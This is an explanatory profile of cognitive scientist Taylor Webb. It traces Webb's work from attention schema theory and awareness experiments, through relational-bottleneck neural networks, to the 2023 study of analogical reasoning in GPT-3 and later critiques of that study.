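# Taylor Webb's career, from consciousness research to reasoning in language models

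## Who is Taylor Webb, and what has Webb contributed to the study of consciousness?

Taylor Webb is a cognitive scientist who studies reasoning in people and machines. Webb is an assistant professor of psychology at the Université de Montréal and an associate academic member of Mila, the Quebec AI institute. Webb's best-known work is a 2023 study with the psychologists Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, in which the AI system GPT-3 solved many analogy problems as well as or better than university students. Webb's earliest research was on how the brain becomes aware of what it sees.

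Neural networks and large language models (LLMs) come up throughout Webb's work. A neural network is a computer program made of many simple connected units, and it learns the strengths of the connections from examples. An LLM, such as GPT-3, is a very large neural network trained to predict the next piece of text.

| Years | Degree or post | Institution | Advisers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2010 | BA in neuroscience, BM in music composition | University of Southern California | |
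| 2012–2018 | MA and PhD in cognitive psychology and neuroscience | Princeton University | Michael Graziano |
| 2018–2019 | Postdoctoral fellow | Princeton University | Jonathan Cohen |
| 2019–2024 | Postdoctoral fellow | University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) | Keith Holyoak, Hongjing Lu, Hakwan Lau |
| By 2025 | Research post | Microsoft Research, New York | |
| From 2025 | Assistant professor | Université de Montréal, with Mila | |

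The entries up to 2024 follow Webb's own CV. *Engineering Sentience*, a 2025 paper on machine sentience by Demin, Webb and colleagues, lists the Microsoft post as Webb's affiliation. Webb announced the move to Montreal, with a start in summer 2025, on the social network Bluesky.

Sources differ slightly on who supervised Webb's doctorate. The CV lists Graziano as the only doctoral adviser and Cohen as supervisor of the postdoctoral year that followed. According to the biography attached to a Princeton talk by Webb (2024), *The Relational Bottleneck and the Emergence of Cognitive Abstractions*, Webb took the PhD at Princeton and "studied with" both. The publication list supports the CV, since Graziano co-authored everything on it up to 2018 and the first paper with Cohen dates from 2019. The biography probably combines two periods at Princeton. The CV omits the dissertation's title, but the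 papers from those years deal mostly with attention, awareness and the brain regions that support them.

### The attention schema theory

Most of that work tested or developed the attention schema theory, which Graziano had begun to set out before Webb arrived. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, start from attention, which they treat as a competition among signals in the brain. A bright flash can win the competition because it is a strong signal, and a person's current goals can also favor some signals over others. The winning signal then has more influence on memory, decisions and movement. Subjective awareness is different from attention, and experimenters measure it by asking people whether they saw something.

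In control engineering, a controller works better if it has a model of whatever it controls. To move an arm, the brain relies on a "body schema", a rough running model of where the body is. If the arm is numb and out of sight, it can still move, but it drifts and overshoots. Graziano and Webb propose that the brain also controls attention using a simplified model of it, which they call the attention schema.

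The attention schema's omissions matter most for the theory. The schema contains nothing about neurons or competing signals because the brain has no practical use for those facts. It represents only the useful outline, in which the self takes hold of an item and can then act on it. Someone looking at an apple has a model of the apple, a model of the self, and an attention schema linking the two. Any report the person gives has to draw on those models, so someone who says "I am aware of the apple" is reporting what the models together describe, which is a self with a mental grip on an apple and no physical means of gripping.

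Graziano and Webb compare this with color. An apple reflects a complicated spectrum of light, the brain computes the much simpler property "red", and people report seeing red. Similarly, attention is the physical process and awareness is the brain's simplified description of it. As they acknowledge, others had already tried to explain why a brain *concludes* that it has a non-physical inner life. Graziano and Webb added the idea that this conclusion is useful to the brain, which makes the theory testable. If awareness helps to control attention, then attention without awareness should still occur but should be poorly controlled.

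### Testing attention without awareness

Webb, Kean and Graziano tested this in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (2016), using a task that measures attention and awareness separately. In the first experiment, 75 people stared at the center of a screen. On two-thirds of trials, a white spot flashed to the left or right for about 50 milliseconds. Two white rings then appeared, one on each side. When the rings immediately followed the spot, they usually kept people from becoming aware of it, and people reported seeing it on only 30% of those trials. When the rings came after a 50-millisecond gap, people reported seeing the spot on 80% of trials. When there was no spot, they reported seeing one 11% of the time.

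Next, a slightly tilted line appeared through one of the rings, and people pressed a key as fast as they could to indicate the tilt. The spot gave no clue to where the line would be. But if it had drawn attention to one side, responses on that side should be quicker, so the measure of attention was a difference in response times:

Δt = (mean time when the line is opposite the spot) − (mean time when it is on the same side)

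The line appeared at one of five moments between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot, to show how attention changed over time. Averaged over the whole period, awareness made no significant difference to how much attention the spot drew, but it did affect how attention changed. Attention stayed roughly level when people were aware of the spot (p = .61 for change over time) and fluctuated when they were unaware of it (p = 5 × 10⁻⁶). At 270 milliseconds, the spot drew more attention when people were unaware of it than when they were aware of it.

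Each point on the curve comes from a different group of 15 people, because testing everyone at all five moments would have taken an estimated seven and a half hours per person. Some of the swing may therefore reflect differences between groups. But each group supplied both the aware and the unaware trials, so a more distractible group should have shifted both curves.

Two further experiments tested other predictions from control theory. Attention normally goes to an irrelevant stimulus and is then suppressed there, an automatic effect called inhibition of return. In 75 new participants who never had to report anything about the spot, this effect appeared at 485 milliseconds on trials timed to make the spot visible, but not on trials timed to hide it. A third experiment, with 26 people and a dot at the edge of visibility, measured attention only 50 milliseconds after the dot appeared. The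 dot's contrast affected attention more when people were sure they had not seen it, which fits the prediction that outside influences disturb attention more easily when it is poorly controlled.

A skeptic could argue that people who notice something can choose how much attention to give it, so no special model is needed. Webb and colleagues answered that inhibition of return is automatic and that 50 milliseconds is too short for a choice. This answer works for the second and third experiments, but they conceded that the rival account might explain the first. They also stressed that passing three tests does not prove a theory. The statistics are another reason for caution, since the three interactions on which the predictions depend have p-values of .02 or .03.

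In the second study, *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention*, Webb, Igelström and colleagues (2016) ran the task in a brain scanner to find regions that respond to awareness itself. Earlier studies had compared seen with unseen stimuli, but people usually pay more attention to what they see, which made it hard to separate awareness from attention. Here people reported the spot on 80% of trials in one condition and 27% in the other, while the attention measure did not differ significantly (25 and 17 milliseconds, p = .21). The largest area of extra activity on aware trials was the temporoparietal junction, a region on each side of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. The intraparietal sulcus, which researchers have long associated with the control of attention, showed no such difference.

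Morales, Mouradi and colleagues (2017) challenged this result in *Measuring away an attentional confound?*, doubting that the two conditions matched in attention. The scanner study had measured attention only at 180 milliseconds after the spot, and the earlier experiments had shown that attention changes differently over time without awareness. Hakwan Lau, one of the critics, later became one of Webb's advisers at UCLA.

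In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness*, Graziano (2018) called the concern legitimate and accepted that attention can never be identical in the two conditions. His first main reply was that the earlier experiment had found similar amounts of attention, averaged over time, with and without awareness. His second was that some participants in the scanner study had paid more attention on aware trials and some on unaware trials, but this imbalance was unrelated to activity in the regions of interest. The second reply is stronger because it deals with the scanner data directly. Still, a non-significant gap of 8 milliseconds does not show that two conditions are equal. Graziano described the study as "only one crack at the question" and asked for converging evidence from other methods.

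### Building a machine that claims to be aware

During the same years, Graziano and Webb also asked what it would take to build awareness. In their 2018 book chapter *Understanding Consciousness by Building It*, they design a robot one part at a time, using only parts that engineers could already make.

The robot looks at an apple. A camera and a computer give it a model of the apple's shape, color and position, so it has that information in the way a laptop has whatever its user types. A language interface lets people ask it questions. It can answer "What's there?" but not "Are you aware of the apple?", because no model inside it contains anything about awareness. Adding a model of the self lets it describe itself, but it still can't answer questions about the mental relation between itself and the apple.

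The last part is an attention schema, which lets the robot reply that it has a mental possession of the apple, that this possession has no physical properties it can describe, and that it is located somewhere inside the robot. If asked whether it is just a machine reading out its internal models, the robot denies having any, because its models contain no information about being models. The language interface is only a convenience. Graziano and Webb maintain that without it the robot would be more like a rat than a person, with the same internal models but no way to talk about them.

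In Graziano and Webb's theory, the brain's model of attention does not produce an actual inner feeling. Awareness is "not generated", and the brain only constructs an inaccurate description of attention. Graziano and Webb compare asking what generates awareness to asking what purifies white light of its colors, an old puzzle that went away once Newton showed that white light is a mixture. They prefer the word "caricature" to "illusion" because attention, the thing caricatured, is real. People who hold that the feeling is the one thing beyond doubt will see this as changing the subject. Graziano and Webb expected that response, and their theory implies it, since a brain with an attention schema would insist on the feeling whether or not there was anything more to it.

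They invited AI researchers to build the machine. Graziano pursued the idea with Andrew Wilterson, but not Webb, in a 2021 paper on a neural network agent that controls its attention with such a model, which Graziano (2021) lists in *Curriculum Vitae*. Webb's last paper on the theory, *Attention control and the attention schema theory of consciousness*, written with Wilterson, Kemper and colleagues, came out in 2020, after Webb moved to UCLA.

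### From confidence to sentient machines

At UCLA, Webb worked with Lau on confidence, the sense of how likely one's own judgment is to be right. Confidence is closely related to awareness, and some experimenters use confidence ratings as a graded measure of awareness. Webb used neural networks trained on a task to model how people judge their own decisions, a method new to Webb's consciousness research. A first paper on such a network appeared in 2021. In a second, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023, Webb argued that the biases in people's confidence are rational given the statistics of natural stimuli. In the 2024 talk, Webb concluded from this work that theories of cognition in general need to be grounded in the statistics of real-world data.

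Webb has also publicly criticized integrated information theory, an account of consciousness developed by the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. The theory ties consciousness to the amount of integrated information in a system, which can in principle be calculated. In 2025 Webb signed a critique of the theory in *Nature Neuroscience*, an updated version of an earlier open letter. Explaining the decision on Bluesky, Webb agreed that the theory's "core claims are untestable even in principle" and that this makes it unscientific. Tononi and others defended the theory, and Webb reposted an essay that found their defense unconvincing. Webb had raised similar objections in the 2018 chapter with Graziano. They dismissed as untestable the view that anything that processes information is conscious, and complained that theories of integration never explain why integrating information should make anyone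 aware of it.

Webb addresses machine consciousness most directly in *Engineering Sentience*, written with Konstantin Demin, Eric Elmoznino and Lau. Demin and colleagues argue that existing definitions of sentience are either metaphysical or too easy to satisfy. In global workspace theory, for instance, information counts as conscious once the brain broadcasts it widely, but broadcasting also helps with remembering, talking and much else. They want a narrower function, and suggest that sentience evolved to help animals distinguish how things appear from what they know to be true. On their definition, a system has "functional sentience" if it processes sensory signals that are both assertoric and qualitative.

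An assertoric signal presents itself as the current state of the world and is hard to ignore, whatever else the system knows. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, for example, two equal lines with differently angled arrowheads still look unequal to people who have measured them. Demin and colleagues express this as a weighted sum, αS + ΣβᵢCᵢ, in which the weight α on the signal S is much larger than the weights βᵢ on conflicting information Cᵢ. The formula fits the illusion poorly, because if the signal dominated the decision, people would judge the lines unequal even after measuring them, and they don't. Demin and colleagues briefly mention an alternative that fits better, in which conflicting information enters only at a late stage, so it can change what the system does without changing how things look.

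A qualitative signal must be immediately available for the system to reflect and act on, concern the system's own state, and have a place in a structure of similarities, so that red, for example, is closer to pink than to blue. An LLM can correctly state that red resembles pink more than blue, but according to Demin and colleagues, this is knowledge about how other people perceive colors rather than about its own state. A person blind from birth might have similar knowledge.

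They test the definition on pain by removing one property at a time. In the first case, a machine detects a signal labeled "sharp pain" but cannot tell whether it is more like a dull ache, an itch or the stroke of a feather. This signal is not qualitative, so it is not the feeling that people know and care about. Learning from text that humans group sharp pain with dull pain would not help, because the knowledge would not come from the machine's own senses. In the second case, the signal is qualitative but not assertoric. The machine checks the spot, finds no damage, and the signal stops having any effect, whereas human pain does not stop just because a person finds no damage. They write that if a machine's pain signals had both properties, it would be hard to imagine that the signals were not distressing for the machine.

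Much of what such a machine needs already exists. The layers of a neural network provide the similarity structure by placing similar inputs close together, and a second network can estimate how far to trust the first, for example by checking how well the first network's past states predict its next one. Demin and colleagues find it potentially worrying that such a machine looks so easy to build. They also see a benefit in describing what it requires, since developers who know what produces sentience can avoid producing it by accident, or at least notice in time that they have. Sentience in their sense belongs to particular kinds of signal, so a designer could give a machine sentient color vision while ensuring that it never has sentient pain.

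An obvious objection is that a machine could meet all these conditions and feel nothing. Demin and colleagues do not try to refute this. They assume functionalism, the view that mental states are defined by what they do, and set metaphysical definitions aside as beyond their scope. They claim only that such a machine would be sentient in a useful and meaningful sense, without being fully conscious as humans are. This is a reasonable way to start research, but the ethical argument needs more support. Avoiding such machines protects no one if they can meet the definition without suffering, and a developer who avoids them may still build a machine that suffers if suffering is possible without meeting the definition. The definition also leaves out unpleasantness. Seeing red can be as assertoric and qualitative as a burn, so something other than these two properties must make pain bad.

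*Engineering Sentience* cites none of the work on attention schema theory. Its second network, which evaluates the output of the first, is closer to the higher-order theories that Lau had defended, and Graziano and Webb had distanced attention schema theory from those. The paper does share an approach with Webb's work at Princeton, which was to specify awareness as a function and ask how to build it. Its warning about accidental suffering is the closest Webb has come to commenting publicly on the ethics of AI. Webb's own Bluesky posts from late 2023 to spring 2025 are mostly about research, and none was found that takes a position on AI risk, regulation or alignment.

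## How did Webb start building neural networks that learn abstract rules?

In 2018, after a doctorate on awareness with Graziano at Princeton, Webb became a postdoctoral fellow there under the neuroscientist Jonathan Cohen and began studying generalization. People can learn a rule from a few examples and apply it to things they have never seen, but the neural networks of the time often failed when test items differed systematically from their training data. Researchers call success in such cases out-of-distribution generalization. On a personal website, Webb connects the human capacity for it to reasoning about relations.

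The ABA rule is a simple example. The first and third items are the same and the second is different, so circle–square–circle and star–moon–star both follow it. The rule is abstract because it depends only on relations between the items. In *Emergent Symbols through Binding in External Memory*, Webb, Sinha and Cohen (2020) cite a 1999 study of seven-month-old infants by Gary Marcus and colleagues. The infants could detect the pattern in made-up phrases such as "ga ni ga" and recognize it in new syllables, while neural networks tended to learn the particular syllables and miss the rule.

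Marcus's study became evidence in an old dispute about what reasoning requires. One side holds that reasoning requires symbol processing, which is computation on variables that can stand for any content, as x does in algebra. A program that checks whether item 3 equals item 1 and differs from item 2 works as well on stars as on circles. The other side, connectionism, holds that general-purpose networks can learn such abilities from experience. Webb, Frankland and colleagues (2023), in *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction*, see a weakness in each position. The symbolic approach has to find the right program, and searching all possible programs often takes too long. Networks can learn from raw images or text, but they need far more examples than people do.

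Webb and Cohen looked for a middle way, building in a preference for relations (an "inductive bias" in machine learning) and letting the network learn the rest. Their first joint paper was *Extracting and Utilizing Abstract, Structured Representations for Analogy* (Frankland, Webb and colleagues, 2019), written with Steven Frankland at Princeton, Alexander Petrov and Randall O'Reilly. Their network learned only to predict each number in a pair from the other, yet it could then complete analogies such as "1 is to 3 as 5 is to what?" It averaged 90.5%, against 25% for guessing, and also worked on ranges of numbers longer than the one it had trained on. Only one of the five designs they tried succeeded reliably. It was built on the assumption that the relation of A to B is the reverse of the relation of B to A.

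### Context normalization

Webb moved to UCLA in 2019 but kept working with Cohen, and Webb's CV lists joint papers from 2020, 2021 and 2023. The first, *Learning Representations that Support Extrapolation* (Webb, Dulberg and colleagues, 2020), introduced a method called temporal context normalization. Frankland, O'Reilly and Petrov were again among the co-authors.

A network turns each image into a list of numbers, each of which describes some feature. The method rescales every feature relative to the other items in the same problem:

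normalized z = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

Here z is the feature's value for one item, μ is its average across the items in the problem, and σ is its standard deviation across them. The network learns γ and β, which start at 1 and 0, so they change nothing at first.

Suppose the feature is size, and the network trains on an ABA problem with sizes 2, 4 and 2. The average is 2.67 and the standard deviation is 0.94, so the normalized values are −0.71, 1.41 and −0.71. A new problem with sizes 20, 50 and 20 has an average of 30 and a standard deviation of 14.14, which gives the same normalized values. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input in both cases, even though it never trained on shapes that large. An ABB problem with sizes 2, 4 and 4 gives −1.41, 0.71 and 0.71, so normalization removes the absolute sizes but preserves the difference between the rules.

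The main test used analogies between green squares that differed in size, brightness or position. The network had to choose the fourth square from seven options. It trained only on small, dim squares near the upper left, and the researchers then tested it on five sets of squares that were progressively larger, brighter and closer to the lower right. With normalization, accuracy was 99.1% on the training set, 77.0% on the nearest new set and 61.6% on the farthest. Without it, accuracy on the same sets was 94.8%, 23.9% and 16.7%, the last of which is close to the roughly 14% expected from guessing. The best of the other normalization methods they tried reached 56.1% on the nearest set and 46.3% on the farthest.

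The method also helped with more varied material. On an existing analogy benchmark with more complicated images, it raised accuracy from 62% to 74.2%. On a task of predicting how a moving square would look next, it cut the average error by a factor of about 12.

An important limitation of the method is that someone has to indicate where each problem begins and ends. When the researchers normalized over five items instead of four, mixing neighboring problems, accuracy on the new sets dropped to between 31.6% and 41.5%. Webb and colleagues replied that much real data has natural boundaries, such as the ends of sentences, and that research on how people divide experience into events suggests ways to detect others. They also defended their very plain images, arguing that more realistic scenes would have made it hard to tell whether a network failed because of the clutter or because it could not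 extrapolate.

### The Emergent Symbol Binding Network

Context normalization removes absolute values, but the part of the network that learns the rule still receives a description of every item. In 2021, Webb, Ishan Sinha and Cohen presented the Emergent Symbol Binding Network (ESBN) at a machine-learning conference. It has two streams. In one, an encoder turns each image into a list of numbers that describes it. In the other, a controller learns the rule without receiving those descriptions. The streams connect only through an external memory with two columns, where each row pairs the encoder's description of an image with a label the controller generates.

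With circle–square–circle, the process runs as follows:

1. The circle arrives while the memory is empty, so the controller gets nothing back. The network stores the circle's description beside a first label, L1.
2. The square arrives, and the network compares it with the stored circle. The match is poor, so the controller receives L1 with a low confidence value. The network stores the square beside a second label, L2.
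3. The second circle arrives and matches the first row much better than the second, so the controller receives L1 with high confidence.

The network makes each comparison with a dot product, which gives a high score when two descriptions are similar. It then converts the scores sᵢ into weights that add up to 1, using wᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and returns the weighted average of the labels. If the second circle scores 5 against the first circle and 1 against the square, L1 gets a weight of 0.98 and L2 gets 0.02.

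For star–moon–star, the controller receives almost the same labels in the same order, while for an ABB sequence it receives L2 at the third step. Whatever the controller learns about labels therefore carries over to any shapes that the encoder can tell apart. Cognitive scientists use the term "variable binding" for attaching a variable to a particular item in this way. The labels acquire their roles during training, without a programmer defining them. When Webb and colleagues examined a trained ESBN on a related task, the labels for new images were almost identical to those for the training images.

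They tested the ESBN on 100 Unicode characters. Each problem showed one complete row that followed an ABA, ABB or AAA rule, and the network had to complete a second row by choosing from four characters. The researchers withheld up to 95 of the characters from training and tested the network on those. When they withheld none, they tested it on new problems made from familiar characters.

| Characters withheld | ESBN | Transformer | Neural Turing Machine | LSTM |
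|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.2% | 98.9% |
| 50 | 99.6% | 97.1% | 97.8% | 97.7% |
| 85 | 99.9% | 92.0% | 93.9% | 92.1% |
| 95 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 64.9% | 62.5% |

The Transformer is the type of network behind LLMs, and the LSTM is an older type that processes items one at a time. All of the networks did well after training on many characters, but only the ESBN could learn the rule from five. The Neural Turing Machine is the most informative comparison because it also has an external memory but lacks the separate streams. In a companion paper, *A Memory-Augmented Neural Network Model of Abstract Rule Learning* (2020), Sinha, Webb and Cohen found that the Neural Turing Machine did only slightly better than an LSTM, and they attributed the ESBN's success to keeping the streams separate.

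On three other tasks, the ESBN scored at least 95% no matter how many characters the researchers withheld. In the most extreme case, it learned to tell "same" from "different" using two characters and four training problems, then scored 100% on the other 98 characters. The next-best network scored 72.3%. These results also depended on context normalization, the earlier method, which every network in the table used. Without it, the ESBN still reached 95.2% on the ABA task with 95 characters withheld, but it fell to chance on two of the other tasks.

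### The relational bottleneck

In 2022 Giancarlo Kerg and colleagues proposed that the ESBN worked because its comparison step passes on only how similar the items are. Webb, Mondal and Cohen (2023) credit them with this explanation in *Systematic Visual Reasoning through Object-Centric Relational Abstraction*. Kerg's group built its own network, CoRelNet, which compares every pair of items at once and needs no external memory.

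In their 2023 review, Webb and colleagues turned this into a general principle, the relational bottleneck, which restricts part of a network to receiving only the relations between items. Suppose 1 stands for "same" and 0 for "different". Comparing the first item with the second, the first with the third, and the second with the third gives 0, 1, 0 for any ABA sequence and 0, 0, 1 for any ABB sequence. A network that receives only these three numbers cannot memorize circles or stars.

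They express the idea using information theory. A network compresses its input X into a representation Z and uses Z to predict an answer Y. A good representation minimizes

I(X; Z) − β × I(Z; Y)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term penalizes details kept from the input, the second rewards information that helps to predict the answer, and β sets the balance. Finding such a representation is hard in general. But if relations alone determine the answer, as they do for ABA, a designer can rule out everything else in advance, and the network has far fewer possibilities to search.

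The review also applies the principle to child development. Children slowly learn to count sets of one, two, three and four objects, then at around five quickly extend the skill to larger sets. In 2021 simulations by Zachary Dulberg, Webb and Cohen, the ESBN showed a similar jump. A Transformer took about the same time to learn each number, and an LSTM took longer with each successive number.

Frankland and O'Reilly were co-authors of the review. Frankland had also worked with Webb and Cohen on why people can keep only a few things in mind at once. Another co-author, Declan Campbell of Princeton, later worked with Webb and Cohen on vision language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text. Mila lists a paper by all three on Webb's profile, so Webb kept working with Cohen after leaving UCLA too.

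### Was the answer built in?

An obvious objection is that these networks succeeded because their designers had already done the hard part, since the ABA rule is about sameness and the ESBN has a built-in mechanism for detecting it. One of the ESBN experiments supports this objection, suggesting that the network didn't need to learn anything about shapes, only how to use the matches. When the researchers replaced the encoder with a random, untrained one, the ESBN scored 100% on the ABA task with 95 characters withheld, while a Transformer with the same encoder scored 27.5%.

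*Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (Altabaa, Webb and colleagues, 2023) introduced the Abstractor, a later network that extends the approach to relations other than sameness. For each item, an ordinary Transformer combines descriptions of the other items, weighted by how strongly the item relates to them. The Abstractor keeps the weights but replaces the descriptions with symbols that identify each item, for instance by its position, without describing it. In an ABA sequence, the output for the third shape would record a match with position 1, whatever the shape. The Abstractor can also process the two items in a pair differently, so it can represent one-way relations such as "greater than". It learned to sort lists of objects from far fewer examples than a Transformer needed. It also did better on five kinds of mathematics problem, although for these the researchers kept an ordinary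 pathway alongside the relational one.

The tasks were also small and artificial. The ESBN received one centered character at a time, and Vaishnav (2023) reported in *Exploring the role of (self-)attention in cognitive and computer vision architecture* that the ESBN and other networks became much less accurate when the shapes shifted slightly. Webb and Shanka Mondal, an engineer at Princeton, responded with OCRA (Object-Centric Relational Abstraction), which first divides a whole picture into objects and then compares them in pairs. After training on five characters, it scored 92.8% on the ABA task with all the characters in one picture and their positions shifted at random. When the researchers replaced its dot products with a more flexible comparison that could pass on details of the objects, accuracy fell to 76.6%.

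OCRA also transferred rules from small and medium rubber cubes to large metal spheres and cylinders in new colors. All of these shapes were computer-generated, and Webb and colleagues expected real scenes to be harder because their objects are less clearly separated and vary in number. Mondal continued scaling up the approach in *Slot Abstractors* (2024).

The main argument for the built-in bias is that it lets a network learn from little data. According to the 2023 review, the ESBN can learn a relational pattern from as few as four examples, while young children typically need fewer than about 20 and standard networks need thousands. By then GPT-3 had solved analogy problems without such a bias, but only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. Learning from little data is therefore a good argument for the relational bottleneck as a theory of human learning,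 but a weaker one for using it in AI systems whose developers have plenty of data.

The theory doesn't fully account for human reasoning, because the content of a problem affects how well people solve it, and a strict relational bottleneck would remove that influence. Webb and colleagues suggested a graded version that lets some content through. They also made a narrower case for the design than in 2020, when the ESBN paper called variable binding a necessary component of human-like abstraction. In the review, they accepted that such abstraction can sometimes emerge in a large enough general-purpose network, and argued mainly that a relational bottleneck needs less data to produce it.

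## What led Webb to test language models on human reasoning problems?

Besides Hakwan Lau, Webb's advisers at UCLA were Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, who study analogical reasoning. People reason by analogy when they solve a problem by finding the relations it shares with another, even if the objects differ. In a classic experiment published in 1980, Holyoak and Mary Gick asked people how a doctor could destroy a tumor with radiation when a ray strong enough to do so would also damage the healthy tissue around it. People rarely thought of aiming several weak rays so that they meet at the tumor. They were more likely to think of it after reading about a general who can't send his whole army down one mined road, so he splits it into small groups that approach a fortress from different directions.

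Holyoak and Lu also built computer models of how people make such comparisons. Such a model has to work out a mapping, which here pairs the general with the doctor and the army with the rays. Most earlier models needed researchers to describe each situation by hand, while neural networks needed long training on the kind of problem they would face. Webb, Fu and colleagues (2022) combined the two approaches in *Zero-shot visual reasoning through probabilistic analogical mapping*, published in *Nature Communications* in 2023. Their model, visiPAM, starts from learned descriptions of realistic images and maps one onto another using a procedure based on theories of human reasoning. Without any training on the task, it did better than a leading deep-learning model. Its answers also closely matched the pattern of people's answers when mapping 3D objects from very different categories.

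### The arrival of GPT-3

Unlike visiPAM and the networks from Princeton, GPT-3 had no built-in mechanism for comparing things. Webb tested it in early 2022 on abstract problems like those in IQ tests. In an interview for *Large language models aren't people*, an *MIT Technology Review* article (Heaven, 2023), Webb recalled being "really shocked" that GPT-3 could solve many of them. "It completely upended everything I would have predicted," Webb said.

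Holyoak put the turning point later that year. In Ober's press release for UCLA, *GPT-3 can reason about as well as a college student*, he said that the group's own model "was still the best at doing analogy problems" until December 2022, when Webb got the latest upgrade of GPT-3. Holyoak probably meant one of the group's models of verbal analogy, because visiPAM works on images, which GPT-3 could not process. The upgrade, text-davinci-003, was the first version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Earlier versions had also done well on some of the group's problems, which fits Webb's reaction in early 2022.

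### The 2023 study

Webb, Holyoak and Lu submitted *Emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that same December, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in July 2023. They compared GPT-3 with people on four kinds of problem. They tested GPT-3 "zero-shot", meaning with no training on the tasks.

| Task | Example | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices | Fill the empty cell in a grid of numbers | 40 UCLA undergraduates | GPT-3 about 80%, students just under 60% |
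| Letter strings | If a b c d becomes a b c e, what does i j k l become? | 57 UCLA undergraduates | GPT-3 better overall |
| Word analogies | Love is to hate as rich is to what? | Students and online participants in earlier research | GPT-3 as good or better on three of four problem sets |
| Story analogies | Which of two stories is more like a third? | 54 UCLA undergraduates | Students clearly better |

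Individual students' scores varied widely, and the best students solved every digit matrix. GPT-3 also tended to do worse on the problems that people found harder. Across problem types, its accuracy correlated with the students' at 0.39 for the matrices and 0.70 for the letter strings.

The digit matrices matter most to the argument because Webb wrote them from scratch. Webb told Heaven that many existing tests are almost certainly in the training data of GPT-3 and GPT-4, so a high score on them proves little. The new problems follow the rules of Raven's Progressive Matrices, a standard intelligence test in which people work out the missing picture in a grid of shapes. Webb replaced the shapes with digits, which GPT-3 could read and which made the problems new to it. The problem below is made up, but it uses the same two rules as one of Webb's:

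| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 2 | 9 6 | 4 1 |
| 4 6 | 8 1 | 3 2 |
| 3 1 | 7 2 | ? |

Each cell has two digits, and each digit follows its own rule. The first digit falls by 1 at each step down a column. In the right-hand column, the first digits are 4 and 3, so the next is 2. The second digits in every row are 1, 2 and 6 in some order. The bottom row has 1 and 2, so the missing second digit is 6 and the answer is 2 6. GPT-3 received each grid as text and had to write the contents of the last cell. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right digits in the right order.

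The story problems test whether a reader notices what caused what. In one, a hunter shoots at a hawk with featherless arrows and misses. The hawk realizes the hunter wants feathers and gives him some, and the hunter promises never to shoot at hawks again. The reader then compares this with two stories about a country that makes clever computers and has a warlike neighbor. In the first, the neighbor attacks and misses, then promises peace after the country offers to sell it computers. In the second, the country sells the neighbor a computer in exchange for a promise of peace, and the neighbor later defeats it with missiles guided by the country's own computers. Only the first has the same chain of causes as the hawk story. When the stories had different characters and settings, as here, GPT-3 did not do significantly better than chance (p = .065). GPT-4, which OpenAI released before the study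 came out, did better in a preliminary test.

Webb and colleagues also tried GPT-3 on Holyoak's experiments. Given only the tumor problem, it suggested injecting a source of radiation into the tumor. After the story of the general, it proposed the converging rays. When they added two irrelevant stories, GPT-3 went back to the injection, but gave the better answer again when told to consider the earlier stories. People in the original research had behaved much the same way.

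GPT-3 failed on a problem from a 1984 study of children. The task is to move gumballs to a bowl that is out of reach, using objects such as a cardboard tube and a walking cane. A story about a genie who moves jewels between two bottles hints at the solution. GPT-3 mostly proposed elaborate procedures that made no mechanical sense, but when asked, it could identify all the main correspondences between the story and the problem. Webb and colleagues concluded that GPT-3 had more trouble with physical reasoning than with mapping the analogy. They acknowledged that the children had real objects in front of them, which probably helped.

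They could only speculate about how GPT-3 solved the other problems. They noted that a Transformer compares every pair of items in its input, much as cognitive models of analogy do. It also uses one set of representations to look up another, which they called "arguably a form of variable binding", the ability Webb had built into the ESBN. But they rejected GPT-3 as a model of how children develop analogical reasoning, because it needed so much text. They also rejected it as a model of how humans evolved the ability, because that text was already full of human analogies.

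### Does a grid of digits test the same thing as a grid of shapes?

Melanie Mitchell, an AI researcher at the Santa Fe Institute who has studied analogy for decades, told Heaven that the study was "well-done" but that "solving digit matrices does not equate to solving Raven's problems." Using digits removes the visual part of the puzzle, where the solver has to pick out the objects and decide which features matter. On Mitchell's own test, which also encodes shapes as text, GPT-4 did worse than people.

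Webb and colleagues had acknowledged the difference in the study. They argued that both tests probably require the same core reasoning, because the students' error rates on digit matrices were very similar to those of 80 people who had taken the original Raven's problems. This is good evidence about people, who pick out simple shapes with little effort, but it can't show how well GPT-3 would have done if it had to find the objects itself. Mitchell's objection limits the study's claim to finding rules in text, where the claim holds.

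### Altered alphabets

Other critics doubted that the problems were new to GPT-3. In *Response* (2023), Hodel and West, two information scientists at the University of Washington, noted that Webb and colleagues had told the journal's reviewers that GPT-3 might have seen letter-string problems online. Hodel and West therefore shuffled the alphabet so that it began x y l k w b f z t, and asked GPT-3 to treat this as the correct order. In some problems, they also replaced a letter with the one two places after it, so x y l k became x y l b.

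GPT-3 scored below 10% on four of the six problem types. It did much better at removing a repeated letter and at sorting, neither of which requires finding a letter missing from the string. Hodel and West had shown Webb these failures before testing any people, and Webb expected people to find the altered problems much harder too. But the 121 undergraduates they tested did about as well on these as on the ordinary ones.

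Lewis and Mitchell (2024) made the changes more gradual in *Using Counterfactual Tasks to Evaluate the Generality of Analogical Reasoning*. They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters, or replaced the alphabet with a list of symbols, and tested 136 people online. Across all the alphabets, including the normal one, people averaged 75%, GPT-3 49%, GPT-3.5 35% and GPT-4 45%. People's scores barely changed from one alphabet to another, while the models' dropped, most sharply with symbols. GPT-4 could nearly always name the next letter in an altered alphabet, so the models hadn't simply misunderstood the instructions.

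In a fuller study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Lewis and Mitchell (2024) also altered the digit matrices and the stories:

| Problem | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Digit matrices, original | 71.5% | 81.0% |
| Digit matrices, empty cell in a random place | 77.1% | 47.7% |
| Digit matrices, symbols in place of digits | 70.4% | 79.2% |
| Stories, correct answer listed first | 78% | 100% |
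| Stories, correct answer listed second | 78% | 72% |

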